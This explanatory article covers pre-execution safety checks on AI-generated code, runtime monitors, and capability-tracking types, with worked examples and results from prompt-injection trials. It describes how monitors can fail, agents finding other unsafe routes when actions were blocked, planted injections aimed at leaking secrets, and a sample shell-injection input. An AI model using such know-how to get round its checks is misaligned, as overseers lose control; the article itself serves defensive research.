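# Safety checks on AI-generated code before it runs, and feedback the generator can use

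## What a check before execution is, and how the feedback loop works

In a check before execution, a separate tool inspects a language model's output before any of it runs. The output may be an ordinary program or a workflow graph, which is a plan written as steps (nodes) and permitted transitions between them (edges). One step might call a model, another might send an e-mail, and a third might wait for a person's approval. If the tool finds a problem, the model receives a description of it and writes a new version.

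The main reason to automate the inspection is that AI writes more code than people read. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) that coding agents had opened on GitHub. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, and a human took part in the review of only about 16%. These figures may understate human attention, because some people will have read the code without leaving a record. Among repositories that receive pull requests from coding agents, the share that merged every one of them unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026, according to *3100 Opinions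 on Code Review in an AI World* (2026).

An agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) may write and run code in the middle of a task without ever submitting it in a pull request. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tool calls often happen automatically, with little human oversight.

### The loop

The language model, or the agent built on it, is the generator. The tool that inspects its output is the checker. Together they go through these steps:

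1. The generator writes a program or a workflow graph for the task.
2. The checker inspects it without running it.
3. If the checker finds a problem, it returns a diagnostic: a message with the rule, the place in the code, the severity and an explanation.
4. The generator revises its output with the diagnostic in its prompt, and the new version goes back to step 2.
5. The loop ends when the checker has no remaining objection, and the output may run, or when the retry budget (the number of revisions allowed) is spent, and the loop gives up.

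Systems differ in what they give the model after a failed check. In *LACUNA*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a running program prompts a model to write a missing piece of the program's code. A compiler checks the piece, and if it fails, the system adds the compiler's messages to the end of the original prompt and tries again. In *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2026) instead gave the model the task, its previous attempt and a single problem to fix, for at most six rounds. They saw little use in more rounds because, after a few, either the problems were gone or the code no longer compiled.

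Sometimes the loop should give up. If a request needs network access that the surrounding program doesn't grant, no number of revisions will produce acceptable code. LACUNA then raises an error with the last diagnostics, which the surrounding program can catch and do something else. In practice, the loop can be short. When Zhao and colleagues ran their agent on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult search questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the generated pieces of code, and the agent needed an average of 0.7 retries per question.

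### What counts as "before"

"Compile time" usually means the stage when a compiler translates finished source code, and "run time" means the stage when the program executes. With agents the two alternate, since an agent may write ten lines, run them, look at the result and write ten more. Here, "compile time" means the moment before a given piece of generated code runs, even if the larger program is already running. In LACUNA, the code is generated only when the running program reaches the point that needs it, but the compiler still checks the whole piece before any of it executes.

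In an example from the same work, a program holds a variable, `balance`, with the value 100. The caller asks the model to subtract 50 and return the new balance as an integer. The model writes one line that subtracts 50 and a second that returns a sentence of text instead of a number. The compiler rejects both lines before either runs, so `balance` is still 100. A system that detects such an error only while the code runs would already have done the subtraction, so a correct retry would start from 50 and return 0.

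The drawback of checking before execution is that the checker needs the complete piece of output. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies and sorts them by when the checking happens. Fifteen check before execution, eight during it and six afterwards, while nine have no defined moment. Checking first allows a system to reject or revise a plan before it has irreversible effects, but it cannot cover actions that the agent has yet to generate. Those are left to the next check or to a runtime monitor, which watches the program while it executes and can block an action.

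### A five-line example

Suppose the task is to show the first five lines of a file that a user names. A model might write this Python function:

```python
import subprocess
def preview(filename):
    command = "head -n 5 " + filename
    result = subprocess.run(command, shell=True, capture_output=True, text=True)
    return result.stdout
```

The function works, but it passes a string to the system shell, which treats whatever follows a semicolon as a new command. A user who enters `notes.txt; rm -r reports` gets a preview of the notes and deletes the `reports` folder.

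A checker can find this without running anything. Examining code without executing it is static analysis. Semgrep, a widely used analyser, has a rule for this construction, `subprocess-shell-true`, which carries the severity ERROR, as Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, list it. A diagnostic built on that rule could look as follows (the wording is illustrative, not actual Semgrep output):

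```
rule:         subprocess-shell-true (OS command injection)
severity:     ERROR
place:        preview.py, line 4
explanation:  The shell interprets the whole string. Special characters
              in the file name can start further commands.
suggestion:   Pass the command as a list of arguments; drop shell=True.
```

With this in its prompt, the generator can change two lines:

```python
import subprocess
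def preview(filename):
    command = ["head", "-n", "5", "--", filename]
    result = subprocess.run(command, capture_output=True, text=True)
    return result.stdout
```

Python now starts `head` without a shell, so `head` treats the hostile input as the name of a file that does not exist. The checker runs again and reports no problems, so the loop accepts the program.

The problem on line 4 is a finding, meaning a single problem that a checker reports and ties to a rule and a place in the code. A finding on output that is safe is a false alarm. The finding on line 4 would be a false alarm if the file names came only from a fixed list inside the program, because no user could then insert a semicolon. How common false alarms are depends heavily on the tool and the code. Dolcetti and colleagues ran Infer, Meta's analyser, on C programs from four older open models, checked all 44 findings by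 hand and judged 5 to be false alarms. Lunghi and colleagues used Semgrep and a second analyser, Bandit, on Python tasks chosen because they tend to trigger findings. A language-model judge considered 39% to 52% of the working programs with a finding to be secure.

The opposite error is a miss, where the checker reports nothing about unsafe output. Suppose the task had also said that users may only see files in one folder. The revised function would still print the top of `../payroll.csv` for anyone who asks, and a rule about shells would not detect that. Misses are harder to count than false alarms because no tool lists what it failed to report.

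A sound checker never accepts output that violates the property it checks, provided its stated assumptions hold. Dolcetti and colleagues state that Infer is not sound. It can miss real problems and also report problems that don't exist. Compilers for well-designed languages come much closer to soundness, but their guarantees are still limited by the property they check and the assumptions they make. The property may be narrow. For example, a compiler that guarantees a function returns a number will accept a function that adds the sales tax twice. The assumptions may also be false. Zhao and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the compiler, the runtime that executes the accepted code and the program that requested it are trustworthy.

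A clean report can mean that the code is safe or that the checker missed a flaw, so measuring whether the loop has helped requires a security or function test that played no part in guiding the generator. For the example above, one could call `preview` with a file name that tries to create a marker file, and see whether the marker appears. Running Semgrep again would add no evidence, because the generator revised the code until Semgrep had nothing to report, which guarantees a clean result. Lunghi and colleagues avoided this circularity by using prepared security tests on one benchmark, live attacks on running servers on another, and the language-model judge on the third, where they compared the judge's verdicts with those of two human experts.

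### Four kinds of checker

Pattern-matching analysers, such as Semgrep and Bandit, search the source code for constructions that have often caused problems, like the shell call above. They are fast and require no preparation from the programmer, but a rule flags its construction even when the task requires it.

Type checkers, normally part of a compiler, work out what kind of value each expression produces and reject a program if those kinds are incompatible. Odersky and colleagues extend this to permissions. Code must have a particular value, called a capability, to use a file or network connection, and code that tries without one does not compile.

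Proof verifiers take a program and a written contract (what must be true when the program starts, and what must then be true when it ends) and try to prove mathematically that the program satisfies the contract. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a system built at Google, a failed proof produces a counterexample or an error trace, which the generator uses to revise the code or the contract.

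Graph checkers examine the structure of a workflow graph to establish, for instance, whether every step can reach an exit. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes an e-mail assistant whose developer forgot to connect the drafting step to the sending step. The paper's checker finds the fault without processing any e-mail and returns a witness trace, the exact path on which a message gets stuck.

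### Refuse, explain or grade

A checker that has found something can respond in different ways, and the choice decides whether there is a feedback loop at all.

The simplest response to a failed check is to refuse to run the output and give the generator no further information. Miculicich and colleagues tried a version of this during execution. Their monitor stops the offending tool call and returns no observation, so the agent has to choose a new course without feedback. In another of their settings, the agent is told which policy it broke and asked for a new plan that complies. A check before execution can also refuse with or without giving reasons.

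The reason given for rejecting code can be very short. In one of the LACUNA examples, the model writes a formula with a variable called `price` in a program that has no such variable, and the compiler locates the mistake with the message "Not found: value price". A bare refusal would not show whether the problem was the variable, the arithmetic or the type of the result, and each wrong guess would use up one of the generator's limited retries. Withholding the reason may make sense where an attacker could be steering the generator, since every explanation also hints at what the checker looks for, but for ordinary mistakes it seems better to give the reason.

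In both of these cases the output stays blocked. A graded report assigns a level to each finding. Findings at some levels block the output, while the others are recorded but don't stop it from running. In the preview function, the shell call would block the output, but a remark that line 4 sets no time limit for the command could be passed on as advice. The runtime monitor of Xavier and colleagues works this way, with four levels of handling: warn, block, halt and escalate. Infer also assigns levels to its findings, but they indicate how likely a finding is to be real rather than how much harm it could do.

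Grading suits some checkers better than others. It is almost necessary for a pattern-matching analyser, because blocking on every finding would, at the false-alarm rates that Lunghi and colleagues measured, reject many programs that have nothing wrong with them. It suits a sound type checker or proof verifier less well, because the value of these tools is the guarantee that no accepted program violates the property, and a system that runs a program despite a type error or failed proof gives up that guarantee for that program. LACUNA therefore has no warning level for code that fails to compile, and the piece runs whole or not at all. The diagnostics go into the next attempt or, once no retries remain, to the surrounding program, and the rejected piece doesn't run in either case.

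## Decide what to settle before the run and what to leave to the run

Suppose an agent must never send an e-mail after it has read a confidential file. A checker can look for violations in the agent's code before the code runs, or a runtime monitor can block the e-mail just before it leaves. Which works better depends mainly on the information available at each moment.

A monitor has a record of one execution up to the present step. The record contains the real file names and recipients, so the monitor seldom has to guess. But it contains nothing about the steps still to come, or about what the program would have done with other input. A static check has the whole program, including branches that run once a year, but it doesn't have the input. It has to reason about every path that the code allows, and some of the paths it considers may be ones that no input can trigger. Take this fragment:

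```python
text = read_file(name)
if not is_confidential(name):
    send_email(text)
```

The code obeys the rule, but a simple checker that looks for any path from a read to a send would raise a false alarm and reject it. A monitor would allow the e-mail, because at run time it has the file's name and can look up whether the file is confidential.

### Why no checker is right about every program

A better checker would take the condition into account and accept the fragment, but no checker can always be right. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that if some programs show a behaviour when they run and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it shows that behaviour. This result, known as Rice's theorem, doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, so a checker can always determine whether the word `send_email` occurs in a file.

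Two lines of code are enough to show the difficulty:

```python
compute()
send_email(secret)
```

If `compute` sends no e-mail itself and either finishes or runs forever, the program sends the secret exactly when `compute` finishes. A checker that always answered correctly would therefore determine whether any given computation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

A checker that can't tell whether `compute` finishes must still accept or reject the program. Rejecting it raises a false alarm if `compute` runs forever, while accepting it misses a real problem if `compute` finishes. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the loop eventually needs an answer, and a timeout has to count as either acceptance or rejection. Sound checkers keep their guarantee by always rejecting in this situation, which causes some false alarms.

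*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives an example of such an approximation. No checker can decide for every program whether it eventually stops, but a checker can decide whether a program stops within 100 steps. It can try every input of 100 symbols, which is the most the program can read in 100 steps. A system that accepts only programs that pass this check never runs one that goes on forever, but it also rejects a harmless program that needs 101 steps.

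The theorem rules out a checker that is right about all programs, but the loop only needs one that works on the programs its generator writes. The generator can also rewrite its code in a form the checker can analyze, so a false alarm may lead to one revision rather than a failed task. Or it can supply a proof with the code. Hamlen and colleagues point out that some properties that no procedure can decide from the code alone become decidable for a program with a proof attached, because checking a finished proof is mechanical.

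### What a monitor can enforce

Monitors have limits too, and these have nothing to do with how clever the monitor is. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that watch the steps of a program and stop it when it is about to break a policy. He defined a policy as a test on the set of all executions that a program could produce. A monitor can enforce a policy P only if there is a test T for single executions that meets these conditions:

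- A program satisfies P exactly when every one of its executions passes T.
- If a partial execution fails T, every continuation of it fails as well.
- If an execution fails T, it already fails after some finite number of steps.

Policies of this sort are called safety properties, and they state that some bad thing never happens. One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. His monitor for it needs only one bit of memory, because it has just two states, "no file read" and "file read". The first state allows every step, and reading a file moves the monitor to the second. The second state has no transition for sending, so the monitor stops the program if it tries to send a message.

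A rule that a customer who pays must eventually get the service does not meet the conditions. However long the customer has waited, the seller could still deliver at the next step, so no partial execution proves a violation. A monitor can block every other action after the seller takes the money, but the seller can still do nothing. Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property, but a monitor can enforce the deadline only if it can stop whatever is counting towards it. For example, it can enforce a limit of 1,000 program steps by halting the program, but not a ten-second limit on a customer's wait, because the clock keeps running after the program halts.

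Information leaks cause a different problem. Suppose an agent reads a salary, then writes "see you on Tuesday" if it is above some threshold and "see you on Wednesday" if it is below. Each message is harmless by itself. The leak comes from the difference between the two possible executions, and the monitor observes only one. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies this result to language-model agents, whose guardrails are execution monitors and so can't enforce rules that compare several executions. The paper cites Fides, a system that enforces secrecy for agents but, as its developers acknowledge, doesn't prevent leaks through a program's choice of branch.

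Monitors sometimes have to approximate too. In practice, a monitor can stop such leaks only by enforcing a stricter rule that also blocks harmless messages, such as the ban on all messages after reading a file.

Schneider's account also depends on assumptions that are easy to violate. The monitor must receive a complete and accurate record of the program's steps, and the program must not be able to alter the monitor's state. Someone has to identify every way of sending a message, including those deep inside the system. The accuracy of the record is a particular worry for agents. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an evaluation of monitoring on recorded agent runs, observes that rules that use timing or relations between data can discriminate better but depend on parts of the record that an attacker can write into.

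### Static analysis and rewriting in the same framework

Six years later, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider put monitors, static analysis and program rewriting into one framework. By their definition, a static analysis must accept every program that satisfies the policy and reject all others, always in finitely many steps. Exact static enforcement is therefore possible only for decidable properties.

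A monitor can do more because it doesn't have to predict what a program will do. For example, a rule might forbid a program from ever writing to the boot sector, the part of a disk that starts the computer. Deciding in advance whether an arbitrary program will ever do so is as hard as deciding whether it will halt. A monitor can enforce the rule by stopping the program just before it writes there.

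A program rewriter changes the code before it runs. The new program must satisfy the policy, and if the original already satisfied it, the new one must behave equivalently. For example, suppose a folder contains a secret file. Untrusted programs may list the folder, but they must behave exactly as they would if the file did not exist. This policy is also a comparison between executions, so a monitor can't enforce it. A rewriter can enforce it by changing every request for a listing so that the result omits the secret file, without determining whether the original program would have reacted to the file.

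| Policy, enforced exactly for arbitrary programs | Static analysis | Monitor | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program stops within 100 steps | yes | yes | yes |
| The program never writes to the boot sector | no | yes | yes |
| The program behaves as if the secret file did not exist | no | no | yes |

Even when static analysis can't decide a property exactly, it may still be able to approximate it. For example, a checker could protect the boot sector by rejecting every program that writes to the disk, but this would cause many false alarms.

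The 2006 paper also corrects the earlier theory on timing. A monitor enforces a rule only if it can still prevent the violation when it detects one. Suppose a service lends a resource to a program and can't take it back. The program signals that it has finished, and the service lends the resource to another program. If the first program then uses the resource again, a monitor will detect this, but two programs already have access and the monitor can do nothing about it. To prevent this, the monitor would have had to intervene when the first program signaled that it had finished, which would have required predicting what the program would do later.

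### The half-executed program

Late detection is a problem even for very small programs, such as the two lines from Zhao and colleagues that should subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return an integer:

```scala
balance -= 50
s"remaining: $balance"
```

Suppose that on its second attempt the model corrects the second line, which produces text, and leaves the subtraction as it is. The outcome depends on when the system found the error:

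| | Run without a check | Checked first |
|---|---|---|
| Balance at the start | 100 | 100 |
| After the faulty attempt | 50 | 100 |
| After the corrected attempt | 0 | 50 |

If none of the code has run, a compiler error saying that it found a `String` where it required an `Int` is all the model needs to repair the code. The second attempt starts from the same state as the first, so the task is unchanged. After a partial run, the model would also have to work out which statements had taken effect and write a different program for the remainder. Alternatively, the system could restore the old state, which is easy for a variable but impossible for an e-mail that someone has already read.

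The protection has two gaps. First, it covers only errors that the compiler can detect. If a correctly typed program makes two bank transfers and the connection fails after the first, the first transfer still stands without the second. Second, the protection applies to only one piece of code at a time. In LACUNA, code that has passed the check can request more code from the model while it runs. If the compiler then rejects every version of this inner code, the actions that the outer code has already taken are not undone. It would therefore be sensible to request the inner code before the first irreversible step.

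### Learning from failures that have already run

Some faults appear only during execution, and a generator can learn from those too. CE-Graph, a method from *Failure-Driven Workflow Refinement* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025), uses failed runs to improve a workflow graph. It runs the workflow on tasks with known answers and keeps a record of each failed run. A language model reduces each record to the step where the error arose and a short description of the error. CE-Graph then groups similar failures, selects the most common group and asks a model for several possible edits to the graph, such as a new prompt for one step or an additional step. It tests each edited workflow on tasks from that group, keeps the edit that solves the most tasks, and repeats the process for up to 20 rounds.

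This can reveal, for example, that a certain step often gets a least common multiple wrong. A static check would miss this error because the graph is well formed and the step returns a number, as it should. The error comes from what the model tends to write at that step.

With GPT-4o mini as the underlying model, the refined workflow solved 55.9% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, compared with 46.3% for the model alone. When Zhang and colleagues adopted edits without trial runs, accuracy fell to 49.1%, so the model's predictions about what would repair the workflow were a poor substitute for running it.

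The refinement used about 1.2 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on MATH, but the larger drawback is that the method can learn from a failure only after it happens. This is harmless when the failure is a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, but not when it is a payment to the wrong account. The authors also concede that working on the most common failures first may overlook rare but catastrophic ones, which are the most important to prevent. A method like this therefore belongs in a test environment with invented accounts and a mail server that delivers nothing. Hamlen and colleagues would even classify a test run that is certain to end as static analysis, since it produces its result before the real run. However, a test run gives evidence only about the inputs tried.

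### Facts that exist only at run time

A test environment can't supply everything either. Several kinds of fact come into existence only during the real run:

- The actual file, host or recipient. A user may type the file name, and a web address may redirect to a different server.
- The text that a model writes when a step calls it. Xavier and colleagues leave harmful model output entirely to runtime guardrails.
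- The current workflow graph, if the framework allows changes during execution, such as adding an agent to a team. The earlier verdict then applies to a graph that no longer exists, and the checker has to examine the new one.
- The time and memory that the program uses. Zhao and colleagues set runtime budgets for these, because their type system doesn't cover endless loops, delays or exhausted resources.

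A static check can still help in these cases. Take the earlier function `preview` and the rule that users may only see files in one folder. A checker cannot predict which name a user will type, but it can establish that the program opens files only through a guard function, which can then compare the real path with the permitted folder at run time. The guard would be of limited use without this check, since the generated code might open a file some other way. With the guard in place, the checker does not have to reject every program that takes a file name from a user.

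### Whether monitoring alone is enough

Checking code before execution may seem redundant if a monitor can enforce more than a static analysis and also has the real values. Some evidence supports this view. In the survey by Dantas and colleagues, runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, and in one study of household agents it reduced unsafe actions by 65%.

The theoretical result is weaker support than it appears, because the monitor in the proof can read the program's text and matches the static analysis by running the same analysis as soon as the program loads, before it executes. Hamlen and colleagues note that real monitors make little use of the program text and typically examine one instruction at a time. A guardrail that inspects one tool call at a time has the same limitation.

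Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. Dantas and colleagues discuss a study on τ-Bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to carry out transactions for customers. Even when 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. Nobody has replicated this study yet, but there is a theoretical reason to expect similar results elsewhere. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which extends the classical theory to agents that use tools, argues that once interventions change what an agent does, a fixed curve of detections against false alarms is in general the wrong way to assess a guardrail. These results show that a count of blocked actions is a poor measure of safety, but they don't show that checking earlier works better, since an agent could react to a rejected plan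 in the same way.

The stronger argument for checking first is that a monitor may step in only after the agent has done something that can't be undone. For example, an agent changing a customer's flight might cancel the old booking and then try to pay for the new one, in a workflow that has no approval step before the payment. A monitor correctly blocks the payment, but the customer now has no flight. Checking the graph first would have found the missing step before the cancellation. Monitoring alone seems sufficient only when the monitor can judge each action in isolation and no irreversible action comes before the one it blocks.

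A monitor's own rules can also contain mistakes, and a system can look for these before the run. *Tether* (2026) describes a monitor for agents. The policy used in its experiments has 24 rules, plus lists of permitted items and exempt paths, so a person would struggle to see every consequence. The system therefore gives a language model the policy, a starting state and a description of a bad state. The model can either write a proof that no sequence of permitted actions leads from the starting state to the bad state, or propose a sequence that does. Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, checks the proof and rejects it if it contains a mistake.

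### How to assign a rule

For a particular rule, the following steps lead to the check, the monitor or both.

1. Name the forbidden event and list every way in which the program could cause it. "Sending" may include a mail library, a web form and a shell command. If the list is incomplete, the check and the monitor will both miss violations.
2. Ask whether a single execution, observed up to some step, could prove a violation. If not, a monitor can't enforce the rule as it stands. Give it to a static check that accepts some false alarms, rewrite the program, or adopt a stricter rule that a monitor can enforce, such as "no messages after reading the salary file".
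3. Ask whether the code or the graph contains every fact that the rule depends on. If it does, and the checker can reach a verdict on most of what the generator writes, use the check.
4. If some of the facts appear only during the run, give those to the monitor. Then use the check to establish that the program has no way around the monitor.
5. Look at what the program does before the monitor would step in. If any of it is irreversible, add a check before execution, even an approximate one.
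6. Decide in advance what happens when the checker can't reach a verdict. Reject the program if a violation would do serious harm or if no monitor covers the rule. Otherwise, let it run under the monitor.

Applied to some of the rules above and a few others, the steps give this division:

| Rule | Before the run | During the run |
|---|---|---|
| The function returns an integer | Check the types | Nothing |
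| A person approves every payment | Check that every path to a payment passes through an approval step | Confirm that the person said yes, and check the graph again if it changes |
| `preview` reads files from one folder only | Check that the code opens files only through the guard | Compare the real path with the folder |
| No e-mail after reading a confidential file | Reject code that always reads such a file and then sends | Remember whether the program has read one, and block the e-mail |
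| No customer's home address in a summary | Check that every summary passes through a filter | Filter the text |
| The program runs for at most 60 seconds | Nothing | Stop it when the time is up |

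## Check generated programs with types that track permissions

Under one rule in the last table, `preview` may open files only through a guard function. This is hard to verify in a Python program, because any line can open any file that the operating system allows. The call could be inside an imported library, or the program could build the name `open` from pieces of text and look up the function that way. Odersky and colleagues avoid the problem by having agents write in a language where code can't reach a file without first receiving a value called the capability for that file. To find out which files a program can touch, a checker then only has to work out which values the program holds, which type checkers do well.

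### Capabilities and capture sets

A file name protects nothing, since any program can write down any name. A capability works more like a key than an address. A program can't make one up and has to get it from code that already has it. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described the idea for operating systems in 1966. In Scala, a general-purpose language that Odersky designed, a capability is an ordinary value:

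```scala
def save(fs: FileSystem^, text: String) =
  val f = fs.access("notes.txt")
  f.write(text)
```

The function `save` can write to the file because its caller passed in `fs`, the capability for a folder. The caret marks `fs` as a value that the compiler should track.

Here the parameters show what the function can use. But a function can also carry a capability that its parameters don't show:

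```scala
val log = (s: String) => f.write(s)
```

In most languages, the type of `log` records only that it takes a text and returns nothing. Yet any code that receives `log` can write to the file `f` without receiving `f` itself, because `log` has captured that capability. Scala's capture checker therefore adds a capture set to the type, listing the capabilities the value may use. *Tracking Captured Variables in Types* (2021), an early account of the idea, describes this set as a certificate that the value holds no tracked variables other than those listed.

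| Type | What a function of this type may use |
|---|---|
| `String -> Unit` | no capability at all (the function is pure) |
| `String ->{f} Unit` | the capability `f` and no other |
| `String => Unit` | any capability |

The set is an upper limit, so it includes `f` even if the function mentions `f` only in a branch that never runs. The checker therefore doesn't have to predict what the program will do, but it will reject some harmless programs.

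A function with a small capture set is acceptable wherever a larger set is allowed, so a pure function is acceptable everywhere. Wrapping a capability in another object doesn't hide it from the compiler. For example, Scala's *Capture Checking Basics* describes a logger `l` that writes its messages through a file system `fs`. If a function uses `l` and the surrounding program allows only `fs`, the compiler looks up the capture set of `l`, finds `fs` in it, and accepts the function. If the program requires a pure function, the compiler rejects this one because `fs` is not in the empty set.

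Capture sets also limit how long a permission lasts. Suppose an agent gets access to a folder for one block of code and tries to keep it:

```scala
val later = requestFileSystem("/data") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("notes.txt").read()
}
```

The block returns a function that would read the file later, and that function has `fs` in its capture set. But `fs` exists only inside the block, so the type of `later`, which is outside, can't refer to it. The compiler has no valid type for `later` and rejects the program.

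Plain capture sets can name only individual capabilities, so a programmer can't use them to allow, for instance, everything except network access. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) sorts capabilities into kinds and lets a type permit or exclude a whole kind.

### From submission to execution

TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types), the system that Odersky and colleagues built, puts these types between an agent and the computer it works on. The agent itself can be written in any language. It connects through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools to agents, and then works as follows:

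1. The agent asks for a description of the available functions, such as those for reading files or contacting a server.
2. It submits a piece of Scala code that uses them.
3. The server compiles the code in safe mode, a restricted form of Scala.
4. If the compiler finds an error, none of the code runs, and the agent receives the error messages and can try again.
5. If the code compiles, it runs in a Scala session, which can keep its variables for the agent's next submission.
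6. The agent receives the output, with any secret content replaced by asterisks.

All access to files, networks and other programs goes through TACIT's library. Code requests a folder, a list of servers or a list of commands, and gets a capability that covers only those. The compiler verifies that the code has no other way to reach a file. At run time, the library compares the real path with the permitted folder, which is the guard that `preview` needed.

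The design treats the language model as an opponent, so even a model that fully cooperates with an attacker should be unable to leak secret data. The compiler, the library and the runtime must be trustworthy. Some tasks also need a second trustworthy language model, which is allowed to read secrets and would typically run on the user's own machine.

### The secret file

Suppose a project has a folder of secrets with an API key in it, and the agent's code tries to copy the key into an ordinary file:

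```scala
requestFileSystem("/project") {
  val secret = readClassified("/project/secrets/key.txt")
  val out = access("/project/notes.txt")
  secret.map { text => out.write(text) }
}
```

The library returns the key inside a wrapper, so `secret` has the type `Classified[String]` rather than `String`. Calling `out.write(secret)` would fail because `write` requires plain text. The agent can work with the content only by passing a function to the wrapper's `map` method (or a close variant), which applies the function to the content and wraps the result again. `map` accepts only pure functions. The function in the example uses `out`, so its type is `String ->{out} Unit`. `map` requires `String -> Unit`, so the compiler rejects the program. In one of the tests, the compiler reported that the capability `outFile` "cannot flow into capture set {}".

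Other routes fail for the same reason. A pure function can't print or request a new folder or server, because each of these requires a capability. If the agent prints the wrapped value outside `map`, it sees only `Classified(****)`. The user sees the real text on a separate channel that doesn't feed into the agent's prompt.

The agent can still write programs that process the file without reading it. `secret.map(text => text.length)` compiles and produces a wrapped number. To summarize the file, the program can send the wrapped text to the trusted model, which returns a wrapped summary that the program can show to the user or save in the secret folder.

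The wrapper also prevents the salary leak from the earlier example, in which the agent's choice between two harmless messages gave the information away:

```scala
val high = salary.map(s => s > 5000)
if high then sendEmail("see you on Tuesday")
else sendEmail("see you on Wednesday")
```

If `salary` is classified, `high` is a wrapped truth value, and `if` requires a plain one, so the program doesn't compile. Moving the two e-mails into `map` doesn't help, because sending requires a capability, which code inside `map` can't use. The agent can still send other e-mails, so this is less restrictive than banning all messages after it reads the salary. The check also causes false alarms. For example, the compiler rejects a function that prints "working" inside `map`, even though this reveals nothing about the secret.

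A sandbox, which limits the files and servers a program can reach, might not stop such leaks. An agent may have legitimate reasons to read the key and contact the company that hosts its model. The leak occurs when data moves from one permitted operation to the other, and Odersky and colleagues point out that this movement never crosses the sandbox's boundary.

### What safe mode forbids

Ordinary Scala has features that let a programmer override the type checker. They have legitimate uses, but any one of them could defeat the wrapper, so Scala's *Safe Mode* lists six restrictions for generated code. The right-hand column gives examples of what could go wrong without them.

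| Restriction | What generated code could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| No unchecked type casts or pattern matches | Relabel the function that writes to `out` as `String -> Unit`, so that `map` accepts it |
| Nothing from the `caps.unsafe` module | Declare a variable as untracked and store the secret in it |
| No `@unchecked` annotations | Switch off the check for the one expression that would fail it |
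| No runtime reflection | Find a method by its name while the program runs, and call it without the compiler noticing |
| Capture checking always on, including for changes to variables | Copy the secret from inside `map` to a variable outside it |
| Global objects only if they are safe themselves | Call a standard Java function that writes files without asking for a capability |

Libraries sometimes need these features. A cache, for example, has to change a stored variable, although its users never notice. A programmer can mark such a module with `@assumeSafe`, and generated code may then call it. The mark can also be used to require a person's approval. In one of Scala's examples, generated code can't reach the mail system directly, but it can call a function marked `@assumeSafe` that shows each e-mail to the user and asks for confirmation. The compiler doesn't check whether the mark is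 justified, so the programmer has to verify the module.

Safe mode deliberately leaves one gap. Its types don't track exceptions (errors that interrupt a program), even though an error message could contain a secret. Almost any code can fail, for instance by dividing by zero, so tracking every exception in the types would be impractical. TACIT instead catches exceptions at run time and hides those that arise from secret data. The drawback is that an agent whose function fails inside `map` sees no error, and the user sees an empty answer.

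The underlying type system has machine-checked soundness proofs. But Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that a further argument is needed to show that safe mode as a whole provides the promised guarantees. For now, those guarantees depend partly on proof and partly on how carefully the Scala developers chose the restrictions.

### Does it stop leaks?

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in material the agent will read), for 120 trials. The simpler injections were notes in the source code. In others, the attacker claimed that the secrets were only test data or supplied finished Scala code for reading them. In another 11 trials, the user asked for the secrets directly or pretended to be someone entitled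 to them. The researchers ran each model through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them as plain text.

| Trials with a leak | Secrets wrapped | Secrets as plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, injections | 0 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, malicious users | 0 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| MiniMax M2.5, injections | 0 of 120 | 3 of 120 |
| MiniMax M2.5, malicious users | 0 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

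Without the types, Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided leaks in 98.5% of its trials, and MiniMax M2.5 did so in 91.6%. These totals overstate the models' safety because most of the trials were injections, which both models usually resisted. When the user was malicious, MiniMax leaked in 8 of 11 cases.

The zeros in the other column don't rule out occasional leaks. A system that leaked in 1% of cases would still have a better than one-in-four chance of getting through 131 trials without a leak. The main reason to expect no leaks is the argument from the types, and the trials mostly test whether the implementation matches it.

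Wrapping the secrets did not make the agents less useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99.2% of the 120 ordinary tasks correctly with the types and 83.3% without them, while MiniMax M2.5 completed 90.0% with them and 88.3% without. Claude's large gain may be an artifact, because without the types it often exceeded its time or turn limit and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection instead of finishing the task.

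The team also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of prompt injections in banking, office work, chat and travel. None of 963 attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one of 963 succeeded against o4-mini-high. In that case, the user had asked the agent to book one hotel, and the attacker had inserted a recommendation for a second hotel into the first one's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews word for word, so the second hotel's name appeared in the answer and AgentDojo counted the attack as successful. The policy allowed the agent to show public reviews to the user, so the answer broke no type rule.

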